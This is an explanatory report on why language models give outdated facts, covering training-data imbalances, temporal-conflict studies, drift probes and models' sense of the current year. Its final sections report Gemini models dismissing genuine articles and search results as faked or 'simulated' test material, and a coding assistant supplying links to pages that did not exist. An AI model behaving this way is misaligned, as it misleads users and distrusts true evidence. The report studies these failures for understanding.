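A rule that keeps only the newest of several near-copies would help with the Quillon Institute's staff page. It would drop the 2025 version, which names Ruiz, and keep the 2026 version, which names Tom Berg. But it would also keep the 2019 interview with Ruiz, because no later page resembles it. A rule that keeps one copy at random could make matters worse. If nine yearly versions of the staff page name Ruiz and one names Berg, it would discard Berg's version nine times out of ten.

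### Nine years against five months

Even perfect deduplication would leave an imbalance, because people have had longer to write about an old fact than a new one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 48 new pages a year name the director of the Quillon Institute. Pages from 2017 through 2025 name Ruiz, and pages from February to June 2026, when the training data end, name Berg. The training data would then include 432 pages naming Ruiz and about 20 naming Berg.

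Now suppose the developer uses ten snapshots, one from the end of each year from 2017 to 2025 and one from June 2026, and removes copies only within each snapshot. If every page stays online, a page from 2017 enters the corpus ten times, a page from 2025 twice, and a page about Berg once.

| Illustrative case | Pages naming Ruiz | Pages naming Berg | Berg's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each page counted once | 432 | 20 | 4.4% |
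| Ten snapshots, copies kept between them | 2,592 | 20 | 0.8% |
| Each page counted once, with output doubling every year from one page in 2017 | 511 | 213 | 29% |

If the text gives no hint of its date, a model that learns these proportions will name Ruiz in all three cases. At a steady 48 pages a year, Berg would have to stay in office for nine years to match Ruiz's total.

Dhingra and colleagues pointed out that web corpora contain more recent documents than old ones, because the web keeps growing and people update old pages. The last row accounts for this growth by assuming that output doubles every year. The delay is then shorter, with Berg overtaking Ruiz early in 2027, about a year after taking office. But a corpus of mostly recent text can still contain little about a recent change, and recent text also discusses the past. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted the phrase "In" followed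 by a year in OLMo 2's main pretraining data, which end in 2023, and found that the most frequent year was 2008.

NIST's list of news about its AI institute has a similar imbalance. Its plain text, which is roughly what a crawler stores, consists of 21 short summaries without publication dates beside them. Ten use the institute's previous name, CAISI, three use the older name, AISI, and two use the current name, CAISSI. (One summary uses both older names.) Training on this page in late 2026 would therefore expose a model to the previous name five times as often as the current one.

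The page also does little to show the order of events. One summary explains that AISI became CAISI in June 2025, but none explains that CAISI became CAISSI. Only five summaries contain a year, and one of those years is 2027, from a deadline for comments. Three contain the word "Today". The list puts recent items near the top, which a person would notice, but a model would have to learn that convention from other pages.

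### New tools and old names

Software companies have run into the same problem when replacing a tool. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes tests from June 2026 or earlier on a program that sets up new projects for SharePoint, the company's document-sharing system. Microsoft was preparing to replace the program. When testers gave a coding agent a set-up task, it wrote the old program's command from memory. When they explicitly told it to use the new tool, it treated the request as loosely worded and still used the old one.

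In one test, an agent wrote in its reasoning that a new tool might exist. It found too little to confirm this and returned to what it called "the standard approach". Microsoft attributes the choice to ten years of tutorials, forum answers and code for the old tool, compared with six months of material for the new one.

That explanation is plausible, but the tests don't establish it. Microsoft doesn't report the number of runs, the success rates or the number of training pages. It also hadn't widely released the replacement yet, so the model may have learned nothing about it. An agent that knows nothing about a new tool fails in the same way as one that has read a little about it and far more about its predecessor.

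Microsoft also found that a model can confuse a new tool with an older one when the new tool's name is generic. A name like "the SharePoint CLI" (a CLI is a program controlled by typing commands) could describe either tool, and the model applies it to the one that appeared more often in its training data. Distinctive names such as Vite or Bun avoid this confusion. This too is an observation from practice, since Microsoft doesn't report testing the same tool under two different names.

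Government AI institutes mostly have descriptive names, so "AI Security Institute" could easily describe the body that most older pages call the AI Safety Institute. The two are one organisation, so a model that merges them identifies the right institute but attaches older claims to it, such as that it works on bias. The shared acronym "AISI" could cause a worse error. Until June 2025 it could mean the British institute or the American one, and the NIST summary about the American renaming uses it without a country. A model that merged the British and American institutes could answer that Britain's is now CAISI. These are inferences from tests on software, and researchers would need to ask models about the institutes to confirm them.

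### When old and new figures blend

A model that has learned two conflicting numbers can blend them into a third, which it can't do with names. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a US Federal Reserve study, tested this with economic growth. The US government publishes a first estimate of each quarter's growth and revises it later, sometimes several times. News stories usually report the first figure, while later analysis uses the revised one.

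The three economists asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, for each quarter's growth rate ten times and averaged its answers. They then found the mixture of the published first estimate and the published revised figure that best matched these averages for 1980 to 2019. The best mixture was 59% revised figure and 41% first estimate when they had asked for the revised figure, and 34% revised figure and 66% first estimate when they had asked for the first estimate.

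Suppose the first estimate for some quarter was 2.0% and the revised figure is 3.0%. The fitted mixture gives about 2.6% when asked for the revised figure and 2.3% when asked for the first estimate. Specifying the version moves the answer in the right direction, but not far enough. Crane and colleagues suggest that much of the training text doesn't make clear when it was written, so the model can't always match a passage to the right version.

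The model may instead have had only a vague impression of how the economy was doing. Its answers would then resemble both published figures, since both measure the same economy. The wide scatter of answers around the fitted mixture is consistent with this, but a vague impression alone wouldn't explain why the balance between the two figures shifted with the question.

Crane and colleagues also found that the model's errors on most of their economic measures roughly doubled over the year before its April 2024 cutoff. The number of quarters is small, but the result fits their suggestion that text about a period keeps accumulating for years, as books and academic papers follow the first news stories. By the same reasoning, a model would be least reliable about an AI safety institute's newest staff numbers or budgets, though the study covered only economic statistics.

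### How far does volume explain the delay?

The clearest support comes from models whose training text researchers controlled. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes very small models trained on problems with two competing sets of answers, one correct and one consistently false. The models favoured the false answer 53% of the time when the two sets were equally common, 72% when 60% of the text was false, and 90% when 80% was false. They thus followed the more common answer even when it was wrong. The experiment didn't test old facts against new ones, but in undated text an outdated fact competes with its replacement in the same way.

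Pythia allows a test on a larger model because its developers trained one version on the original Pile and another on a deduplicated Pile, without the extra copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. Cheng and colleagues found that the second version no longer fit that month sharply and instead matched an earlier month. The size of the shift is uncertain because van Adrichem and colleagues, who took their figures from the same paper, also list March 2020 for deduplicated Pythia models.

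In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic scale, training two models with 6 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. One model received text from 2020 to 2024 in the usual shuffled order, and the other received text from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order. Both then answered multiple-choice questions, such as who coached a basketball team in a given year, with some of the wrong options taken from neighbouring years.

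The shuffled model did best on facts from 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance on facts from 2024, although its training data included that year. More training on the same mixture made almost no difference. The chronological model did best on the year just before its data ended but forgot some older facts. Fabre and colleagues suggest that the shuffled model favoured facts that recur across many snapshots, but they didn't count the repetitions, and the two models' data covered different years. Because the questions named the year, the shuffled model's failure on 2024 was more than a tendency to give the most common answer, and it had apparently learned too little about that year.

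The order of the training text, as well as its volume, affects which facts a model recalls, and changing the order can make it favor recent ones. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, isolated this effect with 25,000 invented people, each of whom appeared 1,000 times in the training text with details, such as an employer, that changed over the years. Models that received each person's records in chronological order did best on the latest facts and poorly on earlier ones. Models that received the same records in random order did reasonably well on every year. The number of pages that state a fact therefore predicts which version a model will recall only if the developer has shuffled the text.

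Much of the other evidence is correlational. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that a small model was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers were common in its training corpus as on questions whose answers were rare. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar relationship in many languages. But facts that appear on many pages also tend to be famous and easy to guess, so these studies can't separate the effects of repetition and fame.

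A correlational result from *KoAGE* (2026), which tested models on recently coined Korean words, is partial evidence against the volume explanation. Words at least five years old at a model's cutoff had appeared in a median of 14 documents, compared with 6 for the newest words, and models knew the older words better. But with the number of mentions held constant, each extra year of age was still associated with a 3.5 percentage point increase in accuracy. Either age helps in some other way, or the documents counted in the study differ from the models' training data.

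A model can also give an old answer when it has clearly learned the new one. Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 in July 2025. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) found at least 20 models that knew of the reform, but when asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of them gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found a similar failure with office-holders. Decades of text about the old provinces could explain the Vietnamese result, but Phan and Nguyen couldn't test this because they varied the questions, not the training data.

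Researchers could test the volume explanation by training several models on shuffled, undated text about organisations that had changed directors, varying only how often each director's name appeared. If the models still gave the old director's name when both names appeared equally often, or when the new one appeared more often, something other than volume would have to be responsible. A less expensive test would be to take models with public training data, count the pages that use each name for the British and American institutes, and check whether the models' answers follow the counts.

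## When a model knows the newer fact and still gives the old one

A model may give the old name of the US government's AI institute, the US AI Safety Institute, either because its training text contained nothing about the later names or because its weights contain a newer name that it doesn't give by default. Adding a date to the question can bring out a name that the weights contain, but a missing name has to come from new text.

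*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, by Hossain, Saha and colleagues, introduces the term "parametric temporal conflict" for when a model has learned both an old fact and a newer one but answers with the old one by default.

### Two inequalities and a filter

Let q be the question "Who is the director of the Quillon Institute?" and let c be the date cue "As of March 2026". The old answer is Ana Ruiz and the new one is Tom Berg. A model is in conflict about this fact if

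P(old | q) > P(new | q)

and

P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c).

P(old | q) is the probability the model assigns to Ruiz's name as the answer to the plain question. Ruiz must be the more likely answer without a date, and Berg must be much more likely with one. In practice, Hossain and colleagues accepted any margin in favor of the new name when a date was given. They compared average log-probabilities per token because longer names would otherwise tend to score lower.

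A model with no information about Berg could also satisfy both inequalities. It always gives one name a higher score than the other, and new wording can reverse the order by accident. Hossain and colleagues therefore kept a fact for a given model only if the new name, in answer to the dated question, met the condition

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n ≥ −3,

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the name's n tokens. The threshold corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token. A two-token name with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.02 passes, with an average of −2.8.

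Long names pass the filter more easily, because the rest of a name is easy to predict once it has begun. A three-token name with probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9 passes with an average log probability of −2.4. A model can therefore count as "knowing" the newer fact even if it would produce the whole name less than once in a thousand attempts.

### How often the two facts conflict

Hossain and colleagues took 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. The posts were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. Each departing holder had served at least 180 days, long enough for some text about them to accumulate. Each successor started within 60 days of the previous holder's term ending. The four models all had downloadable weights, and all were base models because post-training can obscure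 what a model learned in pretraining.

| Model | Facts that pass the filter | Conflicts among those facts | Conflicts in which a short date cue favours the new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 10.3% | 81% |

Conflict explains only a small part of these models' outdated answers. On the plain questions, each model scored the old name higher for 53–54% of all the facts. Adding the "As of" date cue to the question reversed that order for only 2.4% to 7.3% of all the facts, before filtering.

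The cue also switched some answers from the new name to the old one. The totals Hossain and colleagues report imply that this happened on about 2.8% of facts for Llama, compared with 7.3% that switched from old to new. For the smallest Qwen model, the figures are 1.9% and 2.4%. Some of the apparent conflicts therefore probably arise only because the question was reworded and the model has no firm answer to it.

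However, chance alone can't explain all of the conflicts. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, and the two Qwen models shared 38. Both overlaps are about five times what chance would produce, given the number of conflicts in each model.

Heads of state had the highest rate of conflict in every model, reaching 23.5% in Llama. This makes sense if a model has to learn a good deal about both the old and new officeholders before the two facts can conflict. If so, an outdated answer about the director of a small AI safety organisation is more likely to come from missing knowledge than from conflict, though nobody has measured this.

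### What a date in the question changes

A case counts as a conflict only if the "As of" cue favours the newer name, so that cue succeeds in every conflict case by definition. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried a second, shorter cue, such as "In 2022:", on the same cases. It put the newer name ahead in 61–81% of them, so the effect usually holds when the wording changes. An instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact, without a date, put the newer name ahead in only 15–42%.

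These percentages come from comparing the models' scores for two supplied names. When the models wrote their own answers, the short date cue produced the newer name in only 1–15% of the conflict cases tested. Base models often continue a question without answering it. One, for example, wrote that the head of state of Sri Lanka is the President.

Phan and Nguyen tested the written answers of current assistants, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its provinces. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the old addresses when the question mentioned the reform, and 20 models did. When the question instead began with "As of" and a recent month, six of the 20 gave the new province for every address. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave it for only 20% of addresses, compared with 78% when the question mentioned the reform.

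The position of the date also affects the answer. Developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. With reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models given the date there still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. With reasoning switched on and an "As of" date in the question itself, 7 of 8 models never gave the old province alone. Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may treat a date in the system prompt as the current date, but a date in the question as the time the question is about.

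A question that uses an old address may also prompt a model to give the old province. When Phan and Nguyen asked about wards, the lowest-level administrative units, by their new names, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in 85–93% of answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the new names that had also existed before the reform. The wording of the question therefore explains much of the two Claude models' outdated behaviour, but not DeepSeek's. Someone who asks "Who runs the US AI Safety Institute?" is also using an old name, and might get an outdated answer for the same reason.

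Date cues can also introduce errors. When the question included a recent date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 put some places in a neighbouring province even though the reform had not moved them, and their accuracy on such places fell by 18–21 percentage points. Similarly, a model asked for the name of Britain's AI institute "as of December 2026" could invent a new name when the institute has kept its old one.

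The older fact doesn't have the advantage in every subject. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) describes a test in which models answered multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines. When the question gave the year of a superseded guideline, the models' accuracy was only 25–54% of their accuracy on the current one. This test measured whether models could recall an old version on request, whereas the Vietnamese test measured which version they gave unprompted. Still, a model that favoured old text everywhere should have done better on the old guidelines.

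### Copying the model's internal state

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer it has an internal state, a long list of numbers, at the position of every token. Activation patching tests what a particular state does by copying it from one run of the model into another. Niwa and colleagues used the technique in their experiment on dated facts such as Cristiano Ronaldo's clubs. To study conflict, Hossain and colleagues followed these steps:

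1. Run the model on the dated question and save its internal state at the last token after each layer.
2. Run it on the plain question, to which it favours the old name.
3. After one chosen layer, replace the state at the last token with the saved state from the dated question.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, and check whether the new name now has the higher score.
5. Repeat for every layer and every conflict case.

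The copied state switched the answer to the new name in 72–85% of cases at each model's best layer, but almost never in roughly the first 60% of layers.

A high rate near the top of the network is unsurprising. After the last layer, the state at the last token determines the first token of the answer, so copying that state also copies the model's prediction for the dated question. In all four models, the rate stays near its peak through the last layer. The low rates in the earlier layers are more informative, because they mean that the date doesn't affect the state at the last token until the later part of the network. The experiment doesn't show that the old fact is stored in the later layers, or why the model gives it when the question has no date.

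Hossain and colleagues also averaged the changes that the date cue made to the internal state, then added this average to the state for the plain question. This switched 29–62% of conflict cases to the new name. A random change of the same size switched 18–31%, so the direction of the change matters, although the difference was small for Mistral (29% against 24%). Random changes worked often enough to suggest that the old name's lead is often narrow.

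In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four small models on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. For example, two biographies of the same person might name different universities. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, confidence in the answer rose through the middle layers just as it did in a copy trained without the contradictions, and began to fall only at about layer 40. This agrees with the finding that competing facts affect the answer in the later layers.

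Answers about real facts were harder to change than answers about invented ones. Pham and colleagues took the attention output of one layer from the copy of the model trained without contradictions. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. Transferring its output changed about 21% of answers about the invented people, but only 9% at the same layer when the training text contained contradictions about real people and events. These rates aren't comparable to the 72–85% above, because they come from transferring only part of a layer's output.

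### Five kinds of answer

A model can know both facts only if the change happened before its training data ended. Elbadry and colleagues studied drifted facts, whose answers changed after the cutoff. They used dated records of office-holders and company owners to sort answers into five states. These states can also describe answers about AI safety bodies. The examples below are for a model with a July 2025 cutoff that answers in December 2026.

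| State | Question | Answer | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | What is Britain's AI institute called? | The AI Security Institute | The name hasn't changed since the cutoff, and the answer is right |
| Anachronism | What is Britain's AI institute called? | The AI Safety Institute | The name hasn't changed since the cutoff, and this one ended before it, in February 2025 |
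| Stale-recall | What does NIST call its AI centre? | The US AI Safety Institute | The name has changed since the cutoff, and this one had already ended before it |
| Obsolete-current | What does NIST call its AI centre? | CAISI | The name has changed since the cutoff, and this one was right at the cutoff |
| Confabulation | What does NIST call its AI centre? | The Federal AI Testing Office | The name has changed since the cutoff, and this one was never in use |

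A model that gives an anachronism or a stale-recall answer may be in parametric temporal conflict, since its training text could have included the later name. Elbadry and colleagues didn't test for that. In the stale-recall example, a date cue could at best get the model to answer "CAISI", which is also out of date. A model that already answers "CAISI" can improve its answer only with newer information, because that is the latest name it could have learned.

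When asked about facts that had changed, the models gave names that weren't in the record more often than outdated ones. Llama 2, which had the earliest training cutoff, gave 864 names that weren't in the record and 355 outdated ones. Qwen 2.5 gave 226 and 37. These were small models, and a larger one would probably fabricate less, so the ratio may be different in the assistants people use now.

### Detecting facts that have changed

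Elbadry and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal state, to predict whether a fact had drifted. It takes the state h at the first meaningful token of the model's answer and computes

score = σ(w · h + b),

where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts w and b so that the score is close to 1 for drifted facts and close to 0 for the rest.

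The data consisted of 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. Elbadry and colleagues trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They kept all questions about one fact in the same set so that the probe couldn't memorise the answer. Each question named a year, and a late year by itself suggests that the answer has changed, so for the main test they used only questions about years after the model's cutoff.

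They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen drifted case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case that hasn't drifted, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two drifted cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two cases that haven't drifted score 0.6 and 0.2. The drifted case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

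The probe reached an AUROC of 0.80–0.93 across six assistant models. Methods based on the model's confidence, the consistency of its answers or internal signs of correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, close to guessing. One reason is that models are often confident about old names. On average, models were more confident in 31% of their stale-recall answers than in the median correct answer.

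In a simulation, Elbadry and colleagues used the probe to choose which answers to check. They ranked the test questions by score and replaced the model's answers to the top 20% with the correct answers from Wikidata.

| How the 20% were chosen | Share of stale facts caught |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Uncertainty about the answer's first token | 45% |
| How often the post had changed hands before the cutoff | 49% |
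| Drift probe | 63% |

Overall accuracy differed less, at 76.5% with the probe and 71.7% with random checks. Every check in the simulation returned the right answer, but a real search might find nothing or another outdated page. The simulation therefore shows how well the probe identifies questions to check, and a working system would catch fewer errors.

### Why one detector failed and the other worked

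Hossain and colleagues also trained a linear probe, theirs to detect conflict, but it reached an AUROC of only 0.47–0.66. At its most permissive setting, it detected between 3% and 23% of the conflicts. The two probes predict different things, so this result doesn't contradict Elbadry and colleagues' success.

A fact that has changed only once can't be both drifted and in conflict for the same model. For example, the Quillon Institute replaced its director, Ruiz, with Berg in January 2026. For a model with a June 2026 cutoff, the director's identity could be in conflict because the training text could name both people, but it hasn't drifted, since Berg was already director at the cutoff. For a model with a mid-2025 cutoff, it has drifted, but it can't be in conflict because no training text named Berg as director.

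The comparisons also differ in difficulty. Every post in Hossain and colleagues' collection had changed hands, so information about which posts tend to change would have helped their probe little. It had to find the few cases where a particular model stored both names and ranked them in the wrong order. Elbadry and colleagues' probe had to distinguish facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts that hadn't, so any sign that a post was likely to change could help.

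Other features of the experiments may have contributed. The conflict probe read the model's state before the answer began, and the drift probe read it during the answer. The conflict probe's training data also contained few conflicts, only 123 for the smallest model and 399 for Llama. More examples might still reveal a usable signal. For now, nobody can tell automatically which outdated answers a date cue would correct. Hossain and colleagues calculated all their recovery rates on conflicts they had already identified from the records.

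### Signals about events after the cutoff

A model can't have learned about an event its training text doesn't mention, so the drift probe must depend on indirect evidence. The most obvious evidence is how often a post changes hands. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found that six language models consistently represented changeable and permanent facts differently, and with different levels of confidence. The models that Dhingra and colleagues trained on news from several years became less certain about later years, especially about facts that change often, though that test had only 86 questions.

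To check whether their probe was reading changeability alone, Elbadry and colleagues compared it with a formula that uses no information from inside the model:

s = 1 − exp(−ρ(t − τ)).

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff τ, and t is the time the question asks about. The British and American AI institutes both opened in November 2023 and each changed its name once before July 2025, so for a model with a cutoff in that month, ρ is about 0.6 for both. The formula then gives each a 57% chance of another change by December 2026. Only the American name had changed again by then, and a formula based on past frequency couldn't have predicted that difference.

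The probe did better than the formula on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.905 against 0.709. The probe reached 0.777 on facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, where the formula can only guess. It also averaged 0.821 on types of fact absent from its training, so it had learned more than how often a few kinds of job change.

These results rule out the simplest version of the changeability explanation, but a model may have much better evidence that a post will change hands than a count of past changes. Its training text may mention a fixed term, a coming election or a chief executive's plan to retire. Counts can also be poor evidence. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) reports that a test collection using Wikipedia edit counts to identify changing facts misclassified some stable facts as changing.

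Elbadry and colleagues' strongest evidence against the explanation comes from asking two models with different cutoffs the same questions. They chose facts that had changed after the older model's cutoff but before the newer one's. The older model got the higher probe score on 97.5–99.8% of the questions. Because the questions were the same, the facts' changeability alone can't explain the difference.

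That result is less secure than it looks. One comparison used 985 questions, but the whole collection had only 1,994 questions about years after the older model's cutoff, and a fifth of those is about 400. Elbadry and colleagues may therefore have trained the probes on many of the facts in the 985 questions, with the label "drifted" for one model and "not drifted" for the other. Each model also had its own probe, and the two probes' scores may not be on the same scale. A stricter test would use only facts new to both probes and include some that hadn't changed between the cutoffs, for which the scores should be similar.

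Training, especially post-training, might also have included text from after the supposed cutoff, which could have given the model some direct evidence of the change. Elbadry and colleagues found that the probe still worked when they treated the cutoff as uncertain by up to a year, but this doesn't show that later text was absent. The most cautious reading is that the probe estimates which answers have probably changed. Those estimates are enough to decide which answers to check, but they don't provide the new ones.

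Hossain, Pham, Elbadry and their colleagues all examined models with at most 9 billion parameters. The latest cutoff among the drift-probe models was June 2024. Phan and Nguyen tested current assistants but didn't examine their internal states, which outsiders can't see in most commercial models. None of these studies looked specifically at AI safety.

The drift probe would probably be weaker on small AI safety organisations than on national leaders or football clubs. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often each fact's holders appeared near a date or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The probe's AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest, where each fact had at most about 41. Who directs a small institute could easily be a fact in the bottom quarter.

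## What year a model thinks it is, and why it may reject newer evidence

A model needs some idea of how long ago its training data ended to judge which of its facts may be out of date. Suppose a model with a July 2025 cutoff answers questions in December 2026. If it assumes it is still mid-2025, it has no reason to doubt that NIST's AI centre is called CAISI. It may then mistake a genuine page about the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" for satire.

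Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the current year implied by a model's choice of verb tense can differ from the year the model gives when asked.

### The year implied by verb tense

Someone writing in 2026 would usually follow "In 2015 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the words "In [year] there" for each year from 1950 to 2050 and recorded the probabilities of five possible next words. The implied year is the first year for which

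P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will).

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to the past forms and 25% to the other forms after "In 2022 there", but 40% and 55% after "In 2023 there". If the past forms are also more likely for every earlier year, the model's implied year is 2023.

Across 13 base models, the implied year differed by an average of ten months from the year in which the training data ended. The two years matched for four models, were one year apart for seven and were two years apart for two.

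Old pages probably distort this test less than the Wikipedia perplexity test, because this one uses sentences about one year at a time. They may still make its estimates slightly earlier. A page from 2019 that mentions 2022 will usually use the future tense, which makes 2022 look more like the present. This would fit the errors, since eight of the nine wrong estimates were too early.

OLMo 2's training data support a link between the year a model implies and the text it was trained on. Its developers pretrained it first on a large web corpus and then on a smaller, selected one. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted which verbs followed "In [year] there" in samples from each stage. The counts alone implied 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The years implied by the two OLMo 2 models also moved later, from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to 2023 and 2024 after the second.

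A model's implied year can be more recent than most of its facts. The OLMo 2 base models used verbs that fitted 2023 or 2024, but van Adrichem and colleagues also asked the OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff only 4% of the time. They gave a real but older answer 81% of the time and a fabricated one 15% of the time.

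### The year a model states

Van Adrichem and colleagues gave two OLMo 2 models ten prompts such as "Today, the year is" and averaged the answers. After pretraining, the average was 2011 for the smaller model and 2016 for the larger one. The smaller model's answers had a standard deviation of 15 years, so they depended heavily on the prompt's wording. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first step of post-training, both models answered 2023 every time.

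Van Adrichem and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with altered examples to find out why. When they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they shifted all four-digit numbers by a fixed amount, the stated year moved to within a year of the target in all eight versions they trained. Training a model to follow instructions therefore makes its answer consistent, and the dates in the examples largely determine which year it gives.

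The implied year was much harder to change. It matched the target in only one of the eight versions, and it stayed at 2020 for targets of 2017 or earlier.

The two years also depend on different computations. In the larger OLMo 2 model, a single direction in the internal state at the year's last token controlled the verb tense. Copying the component along that direction from a prompt with another year changed the tense. The researchers found no comparable location that controlled the year the model states.

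### Today's date in the prompt

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested how much a date in the system prompt changes a model's stated and implied years by writing "The current year is" followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. A one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, fine-tuned with a similar line in its system prompt, stated the requested year 94.6% of the time, but its implied year matched only 1.7% of the time.

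Those figures come from a very small model. Larger and newer ones gave mixed results without special fine-tuning:

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Implied year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The test is also far more demanding than ordinary use, in which a developer needs to move a model forward by a year or two. A 1.7% success rate is six of the 351 years. The small model's implied year always fell within 2019–2030, so all six successes must be in that range. Some may be coincidences, since a model stuck at 2022 would match a prompt that named 2022. But the implied year was 2029 when the prompt gave 2029, and 2024 when it gave 2041. Prompts may therefore work much better for short moves forward than they do overall.

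Including the date in the prompt is still worthwhile, because an assistant can then usually give the right date and work out how old its training data are. But it doesn't bring the rest of the model's output up to date. In Phan and Nguyen's test of Vietnamese addresses, for example, most models kept giving abolished provinces even when the date was in the system prompt.

Telling a model the date also doesn't give it facts it never learned. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on facts about subjects such as sport, finance and medicine that had changed after the models' cutoffs. Every prompt included the date. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23.3% of the open questions correctly without search and more than 90% with it.

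### Documents that seem to come from the future

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 before its release and couldn't get it to accept that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, reproduces his account. When he showed it articles and images, it responded that he had used AI to fake them, and it listed "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. When he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

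Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* notes that the model's pretraining data ended in 2024. But Karpathy suspected that he had an early version with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt gave an old date, the model was following its developer's instructions over a user's claim, as developers generally intend. The exchange is therefore weak evidence that old training data alone made the model reject the year.

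*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, describes Gemini 3.0 Pro rejecting current information even though it had search results and the correct date in its prompt. When the writer asked which language models were at the frontier, its reasoning treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative, although both had already been released. When the writer asked about an event involving the US vice president, it described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and suggested that someone was testing it. It cited the date in the prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence of a test.

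The writer found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer but took a lot of time and text to get there. For example, when asked who led the US Department of War, it reasoned that news from 2026 resembled an "alternate reality or satire" before naming Pete Hegseth.

Users have reported similar behaviour on Google's developer forum, sometimes with worse results. The thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* shows that the behaviour began before Gemini 3. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, raoul reports that the model treated a 2026 date in a picture of a computer log as a sign of a bug. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user says that a coding assistant offered to add references to a text about a war, then supplied links to pages that didn't exist. Google's ordinary Gemini app gave the same user working links.

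These are all reports from individual users. People are more likely to post a strange exchange than an ordinary one, so the reports can't show how often such exchanges happen. Few of them concern the AI safety field, though the question about frontier models comes close. A model with a 2025 cutoff might well react the same way to the White House order for agencies to write "super intelligence", but this is an inference.

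### Why would a model doubt a true document?

The simplest explanation is surprise. A reader who weighs whether a document is real or invented can use Bayes' rule:

odds after reading = odds before × P(content | real) / P(content | invented).

Suppose a reader starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a document is real. The reader thinks what it describes had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, but a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in an invented scenario. The odds that the document is real fall to 9 × 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.18, or a probability of about 15%.

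The arithmetic is correct, but the 1 in 1,000 may be far too low. Many unlikely things happen over a year or two, so someone who knows that time has passed should expect surprising news. The numbers are invented, and a language model doesn't have to do this calculation, but its reasoning could go wrong in the same way.

Developers may also have made models suspicious by training them to resist manipulation. Attackers plant false statements in documents and web pages to control what a model does. A model that has learned to resist these attacks might also distrust startling claims that are true. This explanation fits Karpathy's exchange, in which Gemini rejected what he pasted but accepted what its own search returned. It fits the February examples less well, because there the model doubted its own search results.

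Another possible cause is that developers train and test models on exercises with invented companies, emails and dates. A model could learn from these that an unfamiliar date usually means it is in an exercise. That would explain why Gemini's reasoning turned to tests and simulations instead of concluding that the user was lying or mistaken.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal research update, examines what its team calls "date confusion". The team measured it with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another developer's collection, used for Olmo 3. They kept the prompts the same but changed the responses that the model learned to imitate.

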